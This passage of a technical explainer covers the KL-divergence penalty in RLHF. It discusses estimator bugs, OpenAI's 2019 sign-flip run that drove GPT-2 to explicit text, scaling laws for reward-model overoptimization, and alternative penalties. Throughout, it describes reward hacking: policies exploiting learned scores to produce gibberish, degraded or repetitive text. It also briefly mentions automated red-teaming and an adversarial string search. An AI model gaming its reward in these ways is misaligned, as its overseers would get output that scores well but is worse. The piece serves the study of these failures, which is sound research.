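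Ziegler and colleagues also made the penalty stricter in another way. They sampled from a sharpened version of GPT-2 and used the same version as the reference model. To sharpen it, they divided the network's outputs by a temperature below 1 before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.7, their setting for the style tasks, a token 1,000 times less likely than the most likely one becomes about 19,000 times less likely. The setting was meant to improve sample quality, but it also increases the penalty on strange words.

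Ziegler and colleagues also measured how much reward a policy could get at a given divergence from the reference model, using the product-review classifier and a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. To estimate the best possible result, they sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β), following the formula for π*. They compared these estimates with the results of policies trained by PPO. More divergence brought more reward throughout the range they tested, but they say it also made the samples less natural. The comparison measured only divergence and reward, so it does not show at what point readers would have noticed the change.

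After two million samples, the trained policies received clearly less reward than the best policy at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap, so some of the early divergence was wasted on changes that did little to raise the score. The formula for π* describes only the end point of training, and a run may stop well before it reaches any gibberish that π* would produce. Texts with a reference probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰ will never appear in samples from the starting model, so the policy can reach them only through intermediate texts that also score well. PPO did find such a route in the unpenalized run of 2019.

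Ziegler and colleagues could not check the formula at large divergences, because doing so would take too many samples from the reference model. At 10 nats, the texts that π* favors appear roughly once in 22,000 samples, and at 20 nats roughly once in 500 million. So nobody knows how far the runs that moved furthest from the reference model fell short of the best policy.

### Errors in computing the penalty

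This explanation assumes that the program applies the penalty in the formula. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that popular software often did not, because of errors in how it estimated the KL divergence from samples.

The plain estimate, K1, is the log ratio log(π/ρ) of the sampled text or token. Many programs instead use K3, which John Schulman, first author of the PPO paper, proposed in a blog post. K3 adds ρ/π − 1 to the log ratio. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, so both estimates have the correct average, but K3 usually varies less and is never negative.

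A program can use either estimate in two places. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, as in Ziegler and colleagues' formula, and use reinforcement learning to train the network to maximize the result. Or it can add the estimate to the loss, the quantity that the training software differentiates to calculate how to change the network.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the second method generally gives the wrong gradient. The divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so a change in the policy affects both the log ratio of each text and how often each text appears. Differentiating the estimate for texts already sampled captures only the first effect. For K1, that effect averages to zero, so the program adds noise to the training but no penalty. For K3, the method gives the gradient of the reversed divergence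 KL(ρ,π), which averages over the reference model's texts instead of the policy's.

The reference model writes the cheerful and gloomy texts half the time each, while the policy writes the cheerful one 90% of the time. K1 is 0.59 for the cheerful text and −1.61 for the gloomy one, so subtracting it from the reward favors the gloomy text, which the policy writes too rarely. K3 is 0.14 for the cheerful text and 2.39 for the gloomy one. Both estimates average 0.37 nats, the correct divergence, but subtracting K3 from the reward discourages the gloomy text and drives the policy further from the reference model.

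The table shows how the average pull back toward the reference model, per unit of β, changes with the share of cheerful text in this example. The last column gives the results Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comedy of Estimators* from training two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Estimate and where the program uses it | Pull toward the reference model | Training |
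|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 2.20 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −2.25 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 4.44 | Stable, with lower accuracy |

When Shah and colleagues put K3 in the reward, training collapsed to some degree, meaning that accuracy fell, at every coefficient they tried from 0.05 to 1. GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, puts K3 in the loss. Compared with that version, K1 in the reward at a coefficient of 0.05 improved the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training. The other model gained 16% and 4%. These experiments used answers that a program could check, and they did not measure how readable the text was.

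*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found a related problem when it used the estimates to assign credit to individual tokens. K3 is never negative, so it can only penalize tokens and cannot mark some departures from the reference model as helpful. K1 worked better for that purpose.

These errors matter more the further the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a small divergence, and K3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct gradient. They suggest that the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when the models are close. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models started far apart, and K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence.

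Programs usually compute the loss one token at a time, which creates a further error. An early token affects which tokens follow, so one strange word may lead the policy into a passage that is very unlikely throughout under the reference model. Tang and Munos point out that a token-by-token loss leaves out this later effect. Subtracting the total log ratio from the reward includes it.

For readability, the main weakness of K3 in the loss is that it barely corrects the strangest tokens. Suppose the policy samples a token that it considers a million times more likely than the reference model does. K1 in the reward subtracts 13.8β for that token. With K3 in the loss, Shah and colleagues' formula gives the token a weight of only one millionth, so the correction has to come from ordinary tokens that the policy still writes. The reversed divergence is similarly insensitive over whole texts. If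 a policy writes the gibberish in the invented example 7% of the time and otherwise matches the reference model, the intended divergence is about 10 nats, but the reversed divergence is only 0.07.

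## What happened when a sign was flipped in 2019?

While training GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a "positive and happy" way, OpenAI's researchers reorganized some of their code and introduced a sign error. Ziegler and colleagues report that the policy trained toward negative sentiment and quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

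"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" calls the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". In that run, the KL penalty still favored natural language. The gibberish in the paper's appendix came from other runs, in which the researchers had left out the penalty on purpose.

### Two signs, four combinations

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" explains that the bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent text, but that the text stayed natural because the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This is puzzling at first, because it would be backwards if "the reward" meant only the reward model's score r. Flipping the score alone leaves the penalty in place and gives readable text with low scores. Flipping both rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model.

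The explanation works if "the reward" means the whole penalized reward, R = r − β log(π/ρ). Negating all of it gives

−R = −r + β log(π/ρ)

The second term is now a bonus for diverging from the reference model, which leads to incoherent text. But if the same bug also flipped the penalty inside R, the program would have computed

−(r + β log(π/ρ)) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

In this reconstruction, the penalty changed sign twice, which left it as it was meant to be, and the score changed sign once. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's announcement shows the faulty line, and other mistakes could have had the same effect. But the output was still natural language, which leaves little doubt that the score was reversed and the penalty was working.

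Adding sexually explicit text to the earlier invented example shows what each combination trains for. This text has a probability of 0.01 under the reference model and a score of −3. Cheerful text has a probability of 0.1 and a score of 3, and gibberish has a probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰ and a score of 8. Everything else scores 0. For simplicity, each group is treated as a single text, and β is 0.1.

| Score | KL penalty | Training maximizes the average of | Best policy writes |
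|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | As intended | r − β log(π/ρ) | Cheerful text |
| Reversed | As intended | −r − β log(π/ρ) | Explicit text |
| As intended | Reversed | r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |
| Reversed | Reversed | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Gibberish |

The second row matches the 2019 incident. The best policy there follows from the formula for the best penalized policy, with −r in place of r:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(−r(x,y)/β) / Z

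In the example, this multiplies the odds of explicit text against neutral text by exp(30), or about ten trillion. Nearly every sample is then explicit, even though the reference model writes explicit text only once in a hundred samples.

That formula doesn't apply when the penalty is reversed. The KL divergence is convex, so mixing two policies never gives more divergence than the weighted average of their divergences. A policy that always writes the same text can therefore get the highest reward. The reward for always writing a text y is its score (or minus its score) plus β log(1/ρ(y|x)). Gibberish gets 15 points from the second term alone. With both signs reversed, its score of 8 is subtracted, leaving 7, compared with about 3.5 for explicit text.

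The program that raises β when the policy has moved too far would make this worse, because with the sign of the penalty reversed, a higher β rewards the policy more for moving further.

In the second row, the penalty works as intended, but the policy still learns the opposite of what the researchers wanted. The penalty depends only on probabilities, so it keeps text readable whatever the score rewards.

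A single mistake can also reverse the score without changing the penalty. A program that minimized the comparison loss as Ziegler and colleagues print it, without the minus sign, would lower the scores of texts labelers chose and raise the scores of those they rejected. The policy would then train toward rejected text under a normal penalty. The paper's successful runs show that its programs did not generally do this, but the double flip in its explanation is only one way to get fluent bad text.

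The penalty's sign is just as easy to get wrong. OpenAI's released code computes a penalty for each token and combines it with the reward model's score, which arrives only at the last token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces that code, explains this step with an example of three tokens whose log ratios are −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64. The example adds β times each log ratio to the reward when it should subtract it. At the code's starting β of 0.15, the policy therefore gains about 0.04 in total instead of losing 0.04. The error is presumably only in the explanation, because the reproduction's learning curves closely match those of OpenAI's code.

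### Why the text was sexually explicit

Ziegler and colleagues use their instructions to labelers, printed in an appendix, to explain why training the policy against happy text did not simply make it write sad text. Labelers were to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, as well as the events described. They were to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as "strongly negative" and not choose it, even if its attitude was positive.

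Labelers could still choose a sad continuation if the other three were sadder, but they were supposed to prefer almost anything to an explicit one, so explicit text should have scored very low. Once the bug reversed the score, the text that labelers had most consistently rejected received the highest reward.

The paragraph about the bug describes the instruction slightly differently, saying that labelers were told to give explicit text "very low ratings". That wording would suit the earlier version of the experiment, in which labelers rated texts from 1 to 10, but the paper doesn't specify when the bug occurred. In either version, labelers would have taught the reward model to give explicit text low scores.

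Those low scores evidently contained real information, because training the policy to seek them produced text that people had been told to reject. In the appendix, training for high scores produced nonsense. But the appendix runs used a classifier of product reviews and had no KL penalty to keep the policy near familiar text, so the contrast doesn't show that reward models are more reliable about bad text than about good text.

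The instruction covered all offensive content, but the authors report only sexually explicit text. This may be partly due to the books GPT-2 had learned from. If slurs and sex scenes scored equally badly, their relative odds would not change, so the policy would mostly write whichever the reference model already wrote more often.

For the style tasks, that reference model was GPT-2 after further training on BookCorpus, a collection of free, self-published ebooks from Smashwords. The excerpts came from BookCorpus too. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) found that 2,880 of the 11,038 files in one copy, or 26.1%, were in the romance folder. Romance made up 16.0% of the books listed on Smashwords in 2021. The copy contained only 7,185 different books, because many were filed under several genres. A folder can't contain two files with the same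 name, so the 2,880 romance files should all be different books, which would make romance about 40% of the distinct titles.

Bandy and Vincent searched the sentences for words on a common list of obscenities and found 984,028 that matched, about 1.3% of the total. A random sample of these included mild swearing, slurs and some pornographic dialogue. One book opened with a warning that it was for adults only. They conclude that a language model trained on many such books would be liable to generate pornographic text. They did not measure how many of the romance novels contained explicit scenes, and a romance novel need not contain any.

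This explanation is uncertain, partly because Bandy and Vincent could not establish that their copy of BookCorpus was the version other researchers had used. Smashwords also hides adult erotica from its public listings by default, and the people who built BookCorpus don't mention turning that filter off, so the most explicit books may be missing.

Even so, the reference model would not have needed to write such text often for the policy to write nothing else. The main sentiment experiments allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats, at which once in about 22,000 continuations would have been enough. Ziegler and colleagues do not report the divergence of the faulty run.

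### The evidence and the retellings

The first-hand evidence is that one paragraph and a nearly identical one in OpenAI's announcement. Neither includes samples from the faulty policy, its scores or a learning curve, and neither reports repeating the run with the error left in. Hugging Face's reproduction covers only the ordinary style tasks. The incident is good evidence that a reversed score can produce fluent text that people strongly reject, but it can't show how often sign errors have this result, or whether a policy trained with other instructions or other books would have ended up producing a different kind of bad text.

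The best-known details of the story go beyond this evidence. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (Writer, 2024) is the script of a video about the incident, written mainly by someone named Jai. In the video, one researcher makes a typo before going home one night, and the team wakes the next morning to find the result. The paper mentions only a code refactor and that the authors were asleep. It doesn't state how many people made the change or whether the run took a single night.

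Writer acknowledges that OpenAI never released the exact details, and calls a deleted minus sign only "plausible". The video's account of the signs agrees with the reconstruction above. The bug flips the sign of the part that rewards coherent text and also the sign of the total, so coherence flips twice and the labelers' preferences flip once. The video also correctly describes gibberish as the problem the penalty was meant to prevent.

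The video describes the task less exactly. In it, OpenAI is trying to make GPT-2 follow the company's values and stop it from helping with crimes, so the bug turns a model meant to be good into an evil one. The actual task was to write cheerful continuations of fiction. In the paper, "maximally bad" means bad by the standards of that task, including its rule about offensive content.

The video adds a feedback loop that the paper doesn't describe. Labelers keep marking explicit text down, the reward model learns from their judgments, and the reversed score pushes the policy further toward explicit text. This is possible, since the paper suggests that labelers could have stopped the run, which implies that people were judging its output during training. New labels normally help correct a policy, but in this run they would have made the reward model more accurate about what people disliked and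 so helped the policy to produce it. The effect might have been limited, because once all four continuations were explicit, labelers could only choose the least objectionable.

Some readers took the incident as a warning about much more powerful systems. A forum post titled *likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* quotes OpenAI's paragraph and treats the error as exactly the type that could cause a hyperexistential catastrophe, an outcome worse than extinction. The incident supports one step of that argument, since a program did optimize effectively for the reverse of its intended goal until the run ended. It doesn't show how likely this is in a system that people test before using. Anyone who had read a few of the policy's continuations would have seen that something was wrong.

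### A stop cord for labelers

Ziegler and colleagues propose a remedy based on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line signal a problem and stop production. A similar mechanism would have let any labeler stop the training run.

Labelers were well placed to stop the run, had they been given a way to do so. In OpenAI's online system, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy generated a sample. If the faulty run used that system, labelers were reading explicit text while the researchers slept, and they could only choose among the continuations.

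The online system also tracked progress by regularly showing labelers two continuations from the current policy alongside two from the reference model, and recording how often they preferred the policy's. A policy that wrote only explicit text should have lost almost every time, so a program could have paused the run when the win rate fell far below one half, without waiting for a labeler to complain.

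Neither safeguard would help if labelers liked the faulty output. On the summarization tasks, labelers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source over human-written ones, although the researchers thought the human-written ones were better. The win rate was very high, and labelers had no reason to stop the training.

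## Does the penalty prevent overoptimization or postpone it?

In what researchers call overoptimization, a policy gets gradually worse while its score keeps rising, and this can happen without it ever writing gibberish. Experiments from 2020 and 2022 measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from the reference model. They suggest that the KL penalty mostly determines how far the policy moves before it settles. It settles before its quality starts to fall if β is large, and afterwards if β is small.

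### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using the same reward model but different values of β. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, labelers at first liked the summaries more, but the improvement then fell behind what the reward model predicted. Eventually, policies with higher reward model scores wrote summaries that labelers liked less.

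Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the policy's divergence from the reference model by five. Policies trained against this reward model ended 3.8 nats from the reference model at a β of 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07, and 19.0 nats at 0.05. For their final policies, the researchers kept β at 0.05 and used a reward model trained on more labels. The smaller of these policies ended 18 nats away, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A policy can therefore diverge from the reference model by much more than the 6 to 10 nats of the 2019 style tasks and still write good text.

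The appendix prints summaries from a policy that went much further, to 250 nats. Its summary of a post about a landlord who hadn't repaired a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" In its summaries of other posts, too, some problem is "negatively effecting" the writer's life and the writer wants it to change. The summaries often use the same profanity and end with "pls halp".

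Stiennon and colleagues remark that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. They therefore fall between good summaries and the gibberish of 2019, which was the same whatever the excerpt. But they may sometimes get even the gist wrong. In one case, the human-written summary describes a girlfriend who covers her tracks on social networks, while the policy's summary describes her snooping through personal things.

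The summaries were supposed to be shorter than 48 tokens. Over 48 tokens, a KL divergence of 250 nats is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. At a β of 0.05, the penalty would have subtracted 12.5 points from such a summary's reward. The policy was presumably trained with a much weaker penalty.

### Measuring the rise and fall

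Having people judge enough text to draw a precise curve is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The researchers treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of texts and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of its choices. They then optimized text against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

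They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, and its KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold score, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

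Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

R is the average gold score, with the starting model's average set to zero. The constant a describes the gain from optimization, and b describes how quickly that gain turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues call these constants α and β, but their β is not the penalty coefficient. Both constants can differ between the two methods and between reward models.

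The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It returns to zero when d is e times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at about 1.5 when the KL divergence is 55 nats, and by about 400 nats the policy is no better than the model it started from.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, a stayed about the same as the proxy grew, while b fell smoothly. If b fell from 0.2 to 0.15 in the invented example, the peak would move from 55 nats to about 400 and its height would double to 3.0. A better reward model thus postpones the decline and allows a larger gain before it. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher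 gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the reinforcement learning formula to direct alignment methods, which train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the formula fit with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of the text did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse. The rise and fall therefore also occurs without PPO or a separate reward model.

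The gold model is a weak point in the 2022 experiment. One of the printed questions is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23. Among 100, its top answer was one about a tornado, at 0.90. The gold model scored the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48, which exposed the proxy's error. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model scored that 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment can detect errors only where the two models disagree, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correlation between reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real labelers.

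All of these wrong answers were in fluent English, and best-of-30,000 sampling diverges from the reference model by only 9.3 nats. A policy can stay close enough to the reference model to write readable text and still produce bad answers.

### A penalty that works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without any KL penalty. The gold score still rose before it fell, so leaving out the penalty doesn't immediately lead to bad text. The 2019 run that produced "easily easily easily" differed in several ways, including its reward, which came from a classifier of product reviews.

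Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with penalties of different strengths. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With a strong enough penalty, it leveled off. But at any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. They therefore compare the penalty to early stopping, since training without a penalty and stopping at the same divergence would have given about the same gold score.

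The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. This makes sense, because the penalty discourages changes that increase the divergence without improving the proxy score. But the gold score did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two scores was wider with the penalty.

If the penalty only stops training early, researchers still have to know when to stop. They can't use the proxy score to decide, since it keeps rising after the quality of the samples peaks. They can have people judge samples at several KL divergences, as Stiennon and colleagues did, but they have to repeat this for each new reward model.

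Retraining the reward model on fresh labels could change the curve. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining it k times at equal intervals increases the final gold score by b d log k. In the invented example, four rounds would add about 2.0 to the peak score of 1.5. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up.

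The comparison with early stopping is less certain than the rise and fall. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they tested it with only one policy size and one reward model size. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's movement from its starting point, and they do not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. The 2025 experiments on KL estimators are another reason for caution, because the way the program applied the penalty affected the model's accuracy. That would not happen if every penalty simply stopped training at some distance from the starting point.

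### Repetition at weak penalties

A policy can lose most of its variety while its text remains readable. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write questions that would provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. The reward came from a classifier applied to the replies. The training loss was a weighted average of a reinforcement learning loss and a KL penalty, and they tried penalty weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4.

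At a penalty weight of 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" At 0.4, the questions were about as varied as those that paid workers had written for the same purpose. This is a modest change in the penalty's weight relative to the reinforcement learning loss, from 0.43 to 0.67.

The repetitive questions made sense and did provoke offensive replies, so the policy kept producing them. An average gold score like the one Gao and colleagues measured would not reveal the repetition, because the gold model scores each text separately.

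### When a small divergence is too much

Stopping early helps only if a policy can't do much harm at a small divergence. Kwa and colleagues worked out when a few texts with hugely inflated scores can make even a strict limit on divergence ineffective.

They treat the learned score as the sum of a text's true quality and an error. Their conclusion depends on how often very large errors occur in text from the reference model. The errors are light-tailed if the probability of an error above t eventually falls at least exponentially as t increases, as it does for a bell curve. They are heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential, for example in proportion to 1/t³.

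Suppose that a fraction 10/t of a policy's texts have an error of at least t, and that the policy otherwise writes exactly what the reference model would. The texts with these errors add at least 10 points to the policy's average score, whatever the value of t. The table shows the KL divergence this requires if the reference model's chance of writing such a text is 1/t³ (heavy tail) or e⁻ᵗ (light tail).

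| Error t | Share of the policy's texts | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, a text with ten times the error is a thousand times rarer, but the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. The policy has to produce the text only a tenth as often to gain the same reward, so the total divergence falls. The policy can therefore gain the 10 points, or any other number, with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Almost all of its text is still ordinary text from the reference model, so the true quality of its output hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

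The formula for the best penalized policy doesn't work in this case. Its normalizing constant Z is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for a heavy-tailed score no matter how large the coefficient β is. A model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its scores can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but the argument still applies if they reach large enough values.

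The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say the result depends on how training proceeds, and PPO may never sample texts this rare.

The conclusion is much more favorable when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises true quality without limit, if quality itself has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues had given a simpler version of the argument. If the error is normally distributed noise unrelated to quality, choosing texts with higher scores always raises their expected quality, though by less than the increase in score, so the gold score would never fall.

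To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, but the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

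Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method other researchers had developed for attacking chatbots. The best string scored only a few points above ordinary text, and its probability under the chat model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. The string was 133 tokens long, so that is about 10 nats per token, close to what random tokens would give. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and gain only two or three hundredths of a point in average score.

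This makes catastrophic Goodhart seem less likely, at least for those two models and that search. But it also makes the results of Stiennon and Gao harder to explain, since light-tailed, independent errors should not make quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent, because the features a reward model overrates may themselves make the text worse, as with the clipped, pleading style of the 250-nat summaries. They mention that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

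Unbiased errors are not enough to prevent overoptimization either. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve, and the score is exact for unusually good or bad texts but noisy for average ones. The noise varies more than quality does, so the highest scores go almost entirely to average texts whose errors raised their scores. Selecting more strictly never produces text more than one standard deviation above average.

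### Making rare text more expensive

A natural response to the weakness of the logarithm is to remove it. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two models' probabilities instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π,ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) − 1

In the heavy-tailed table, as the errors become larger and rarer, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 10,000 to about a million.

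It also limits how misleading the score can be. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward model's error on the reference model's texts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the policy's texts differs from its average error on the reference model's texts by at most s√χ². This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, as long as s is finite. Labels on the reference model's texts can reduce s, but no finite number of them shows how a reward model scores text it has never seen.

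*Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds a definition of reward hacking on this idea. The learned score must be correlated with true reward on the reference policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for the learned score then gets less true reward than the reference policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the result, the right strength for the penalty is

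λ = σ √(1 − c²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the learned score and c is its correlation with true reward. At a correlation of 0.8, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 1 has to raise its score by more than 0.6 standard deviations before improvement is certain. With perfect correlation no penalty is needed. In practice researchers don't know c, and estimating it takes the kind of reliable judgments that the learned score was meant to replace.

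*Correlated Proxies* tested the method in several environments designed to study reward hacking. The chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than the KL penalty was, and it often led to a higher true reward. Penalizing changes in the situations a policy reached, as well as in the actions it chose, improved performance in every environment. For a language model, a penalty on the probability of the whole text already takes into account where early tokens lead.

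Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the chi-squared divergence to direct preference optimization (DPO), a direct alignment method. The formula for the best penalized policy ties a text's reward to β log(π/ρ), so DPO uses this quantity in the comparison loss in place of the reward model's score. Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty implicit in DPO is too weak to prevent overfitting to the comparisons. They add the ratio π/ρ to its logarithm, which takes one line of code. They prove that the number of comparisons needed then depends on how well the data cover one good policy, rather than every policy that training might reach.

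In the earlier invented example of cheerful text and gibberish, the best policy under a KL penalty with a β of 0.03 writes almost nothing but gibberish. Under a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient, the best policy writes cheerful text, and the share of gibberish is below 10⁻⁶². The results differ because a text's probability grows exponentially with its score under a KL penalty, but only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold under a chi-squared penalty.

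But a chi-squared penalty also penalizes good text that is rare under the reference model much more than a KL penalty does. If a policy always produces something that the reference model writes once in a million samples, its KL divergence is 13.8 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million. A chi-squared penalty is therefore safer when the reference model is already fairly good at the task, but a poor choice when training has to find something new.

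### Alternatives to limiting distance

Another approach restricts only changes that take the policy beyond the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) checks whether each token could have come from the "behavior policy", the distribution that produced that data. It changes how future reward is estimated so that training steers the policy away from responses containing unsupported tokens. The policy remains free to change how often it chooses each familiar response, which a KL penalty would discourage.

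The paper proves that training steadily improves the policy until it reaches the one with the highest learned score among those that use only supported tokens. The guarantee does not cover the score's errors on familiar text, such as a preference for long summaries. It also depends on how much probability a token needs for the program to count it as supported, because a language model gives almost every token some probability.

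Proposals from 2026 question whether distance from the reference model is the right thing to control. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn. Its method instead steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly, on the theory that sharp peaks in the learned score are more likely to be errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the theorem linking this flatness to accuracy needs extra assumptions, including continuous actions. Language models choose among discrete tokens, so the case for the method depends more on its experiments than on the theorem.

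*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues for correcting the reward rather than relying on a KL penalty. According to the paper, the penalty reduces overoptimization by confining the policy to a smaller region, but the policy still maximizes the same faulty score inside that region. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' comparison of the penalty to early stopping.

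*Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes a similar point about rewards from automatic answer checks. The penalty limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. If a faulty checker accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, the penalty favors keeping their proportions the same as in the reference model.

Keeping those proportions can do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied a setting in which training made a policy less likely than its starting model to exploit a faulty checker. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered average accuracy over ten runs from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty had pulled the policy back toward the starting model's mixture of right answers and wrong answers that the checker accepted, which was worse than the one training would otherwise have reached.

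## What do the episodes show about reward models?

One explanation of high-scoring gibberish is that the reward model's training data contained no gibberish. Labelers compare texts that a language model wrote, so their choices do little to determine the score of a string like "easily easily easily", and the scores of such strings would be arbitrary. A stronger claim is that there is an adversarial region, a large set of bad texts with very high scores, and that training a policy to maximize the score reliably leads there.

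If the scores for strange text are arbitrary, most of it should get unremarkable scores, different reward models should make different mistakes, and fresh labels should correct them. If there is instead an adversarial region, fresh labels may only push the policy into another part of it.

### Arbitrary scores and orderly ones

Arbitrary scores would be enough to produce adversarial inputs. Suppose each of the e²⁶⁰, or about 10¹¹³, possible strings of 24 tokens had a score drawn independently at random from a bell curve. Roughly 10⁹⁸ strings would then score more than 8 standard deviations above average, and nearly all of them would be nonsense. The two readings are compatible to this extent, because a lack of training explains how the errors arise.

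But a policy would almost never find random errors. Only about 6 strings in 10¹⁶ would score that high, and the best of two million samples, the usual number in the 2019 runs, would score about 5 standard deviations above average. Finding one high-scoring string also wouldn't help the policy find another. PPO improves a text gradually, so it can reliably find an adversarial region only if similar strings there have similar scores.

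The gibberish of 2019 repeated language common in favorable product reviews, such as "easily", "instantly" and "Love this ride". The classifier had presumably learned to count such words as signs of a positive review, and adding more of them kept raising the score after the text had stopped resembling a review. The error came from applying a pattern that was reliable in real reviews to strings where it meant nothing.

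### How much gibberish scored highly in 2019?

The run with an entropy bonus gives a rough idea of the region's size. Ziegler and colleagues set the bonus to target 30 nats of entropy, and the policy scored about 8.0 on average, the same as the policy that wrote a single string. If the policy met the target, it spread its output over roughly e³⁰, or 10¹³, continuations. The target works out to 1.25 nats per token, equivalent to an even choice among three or four tokens at each of the 24 positions. The printed samples fit this estimate, since they reuse a small stock of words such as "instantly", "Liam" and "prisingly".

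The figure of 10¹³ is an inference. It assumes that the policy's entropy was close to the target, since the paper doesn't report the actual value, and that the policy spread its output fairly evenly, which entropy alone does not guarantee. A policy that wrote one string 89% of the time and random tokens otherwise would also have about 30 nats of entropy. That seems unlikely here, because the paper prints two continuations for each of the three excerpts and they always differ, which would happen only about 1% of the time with such a policy.

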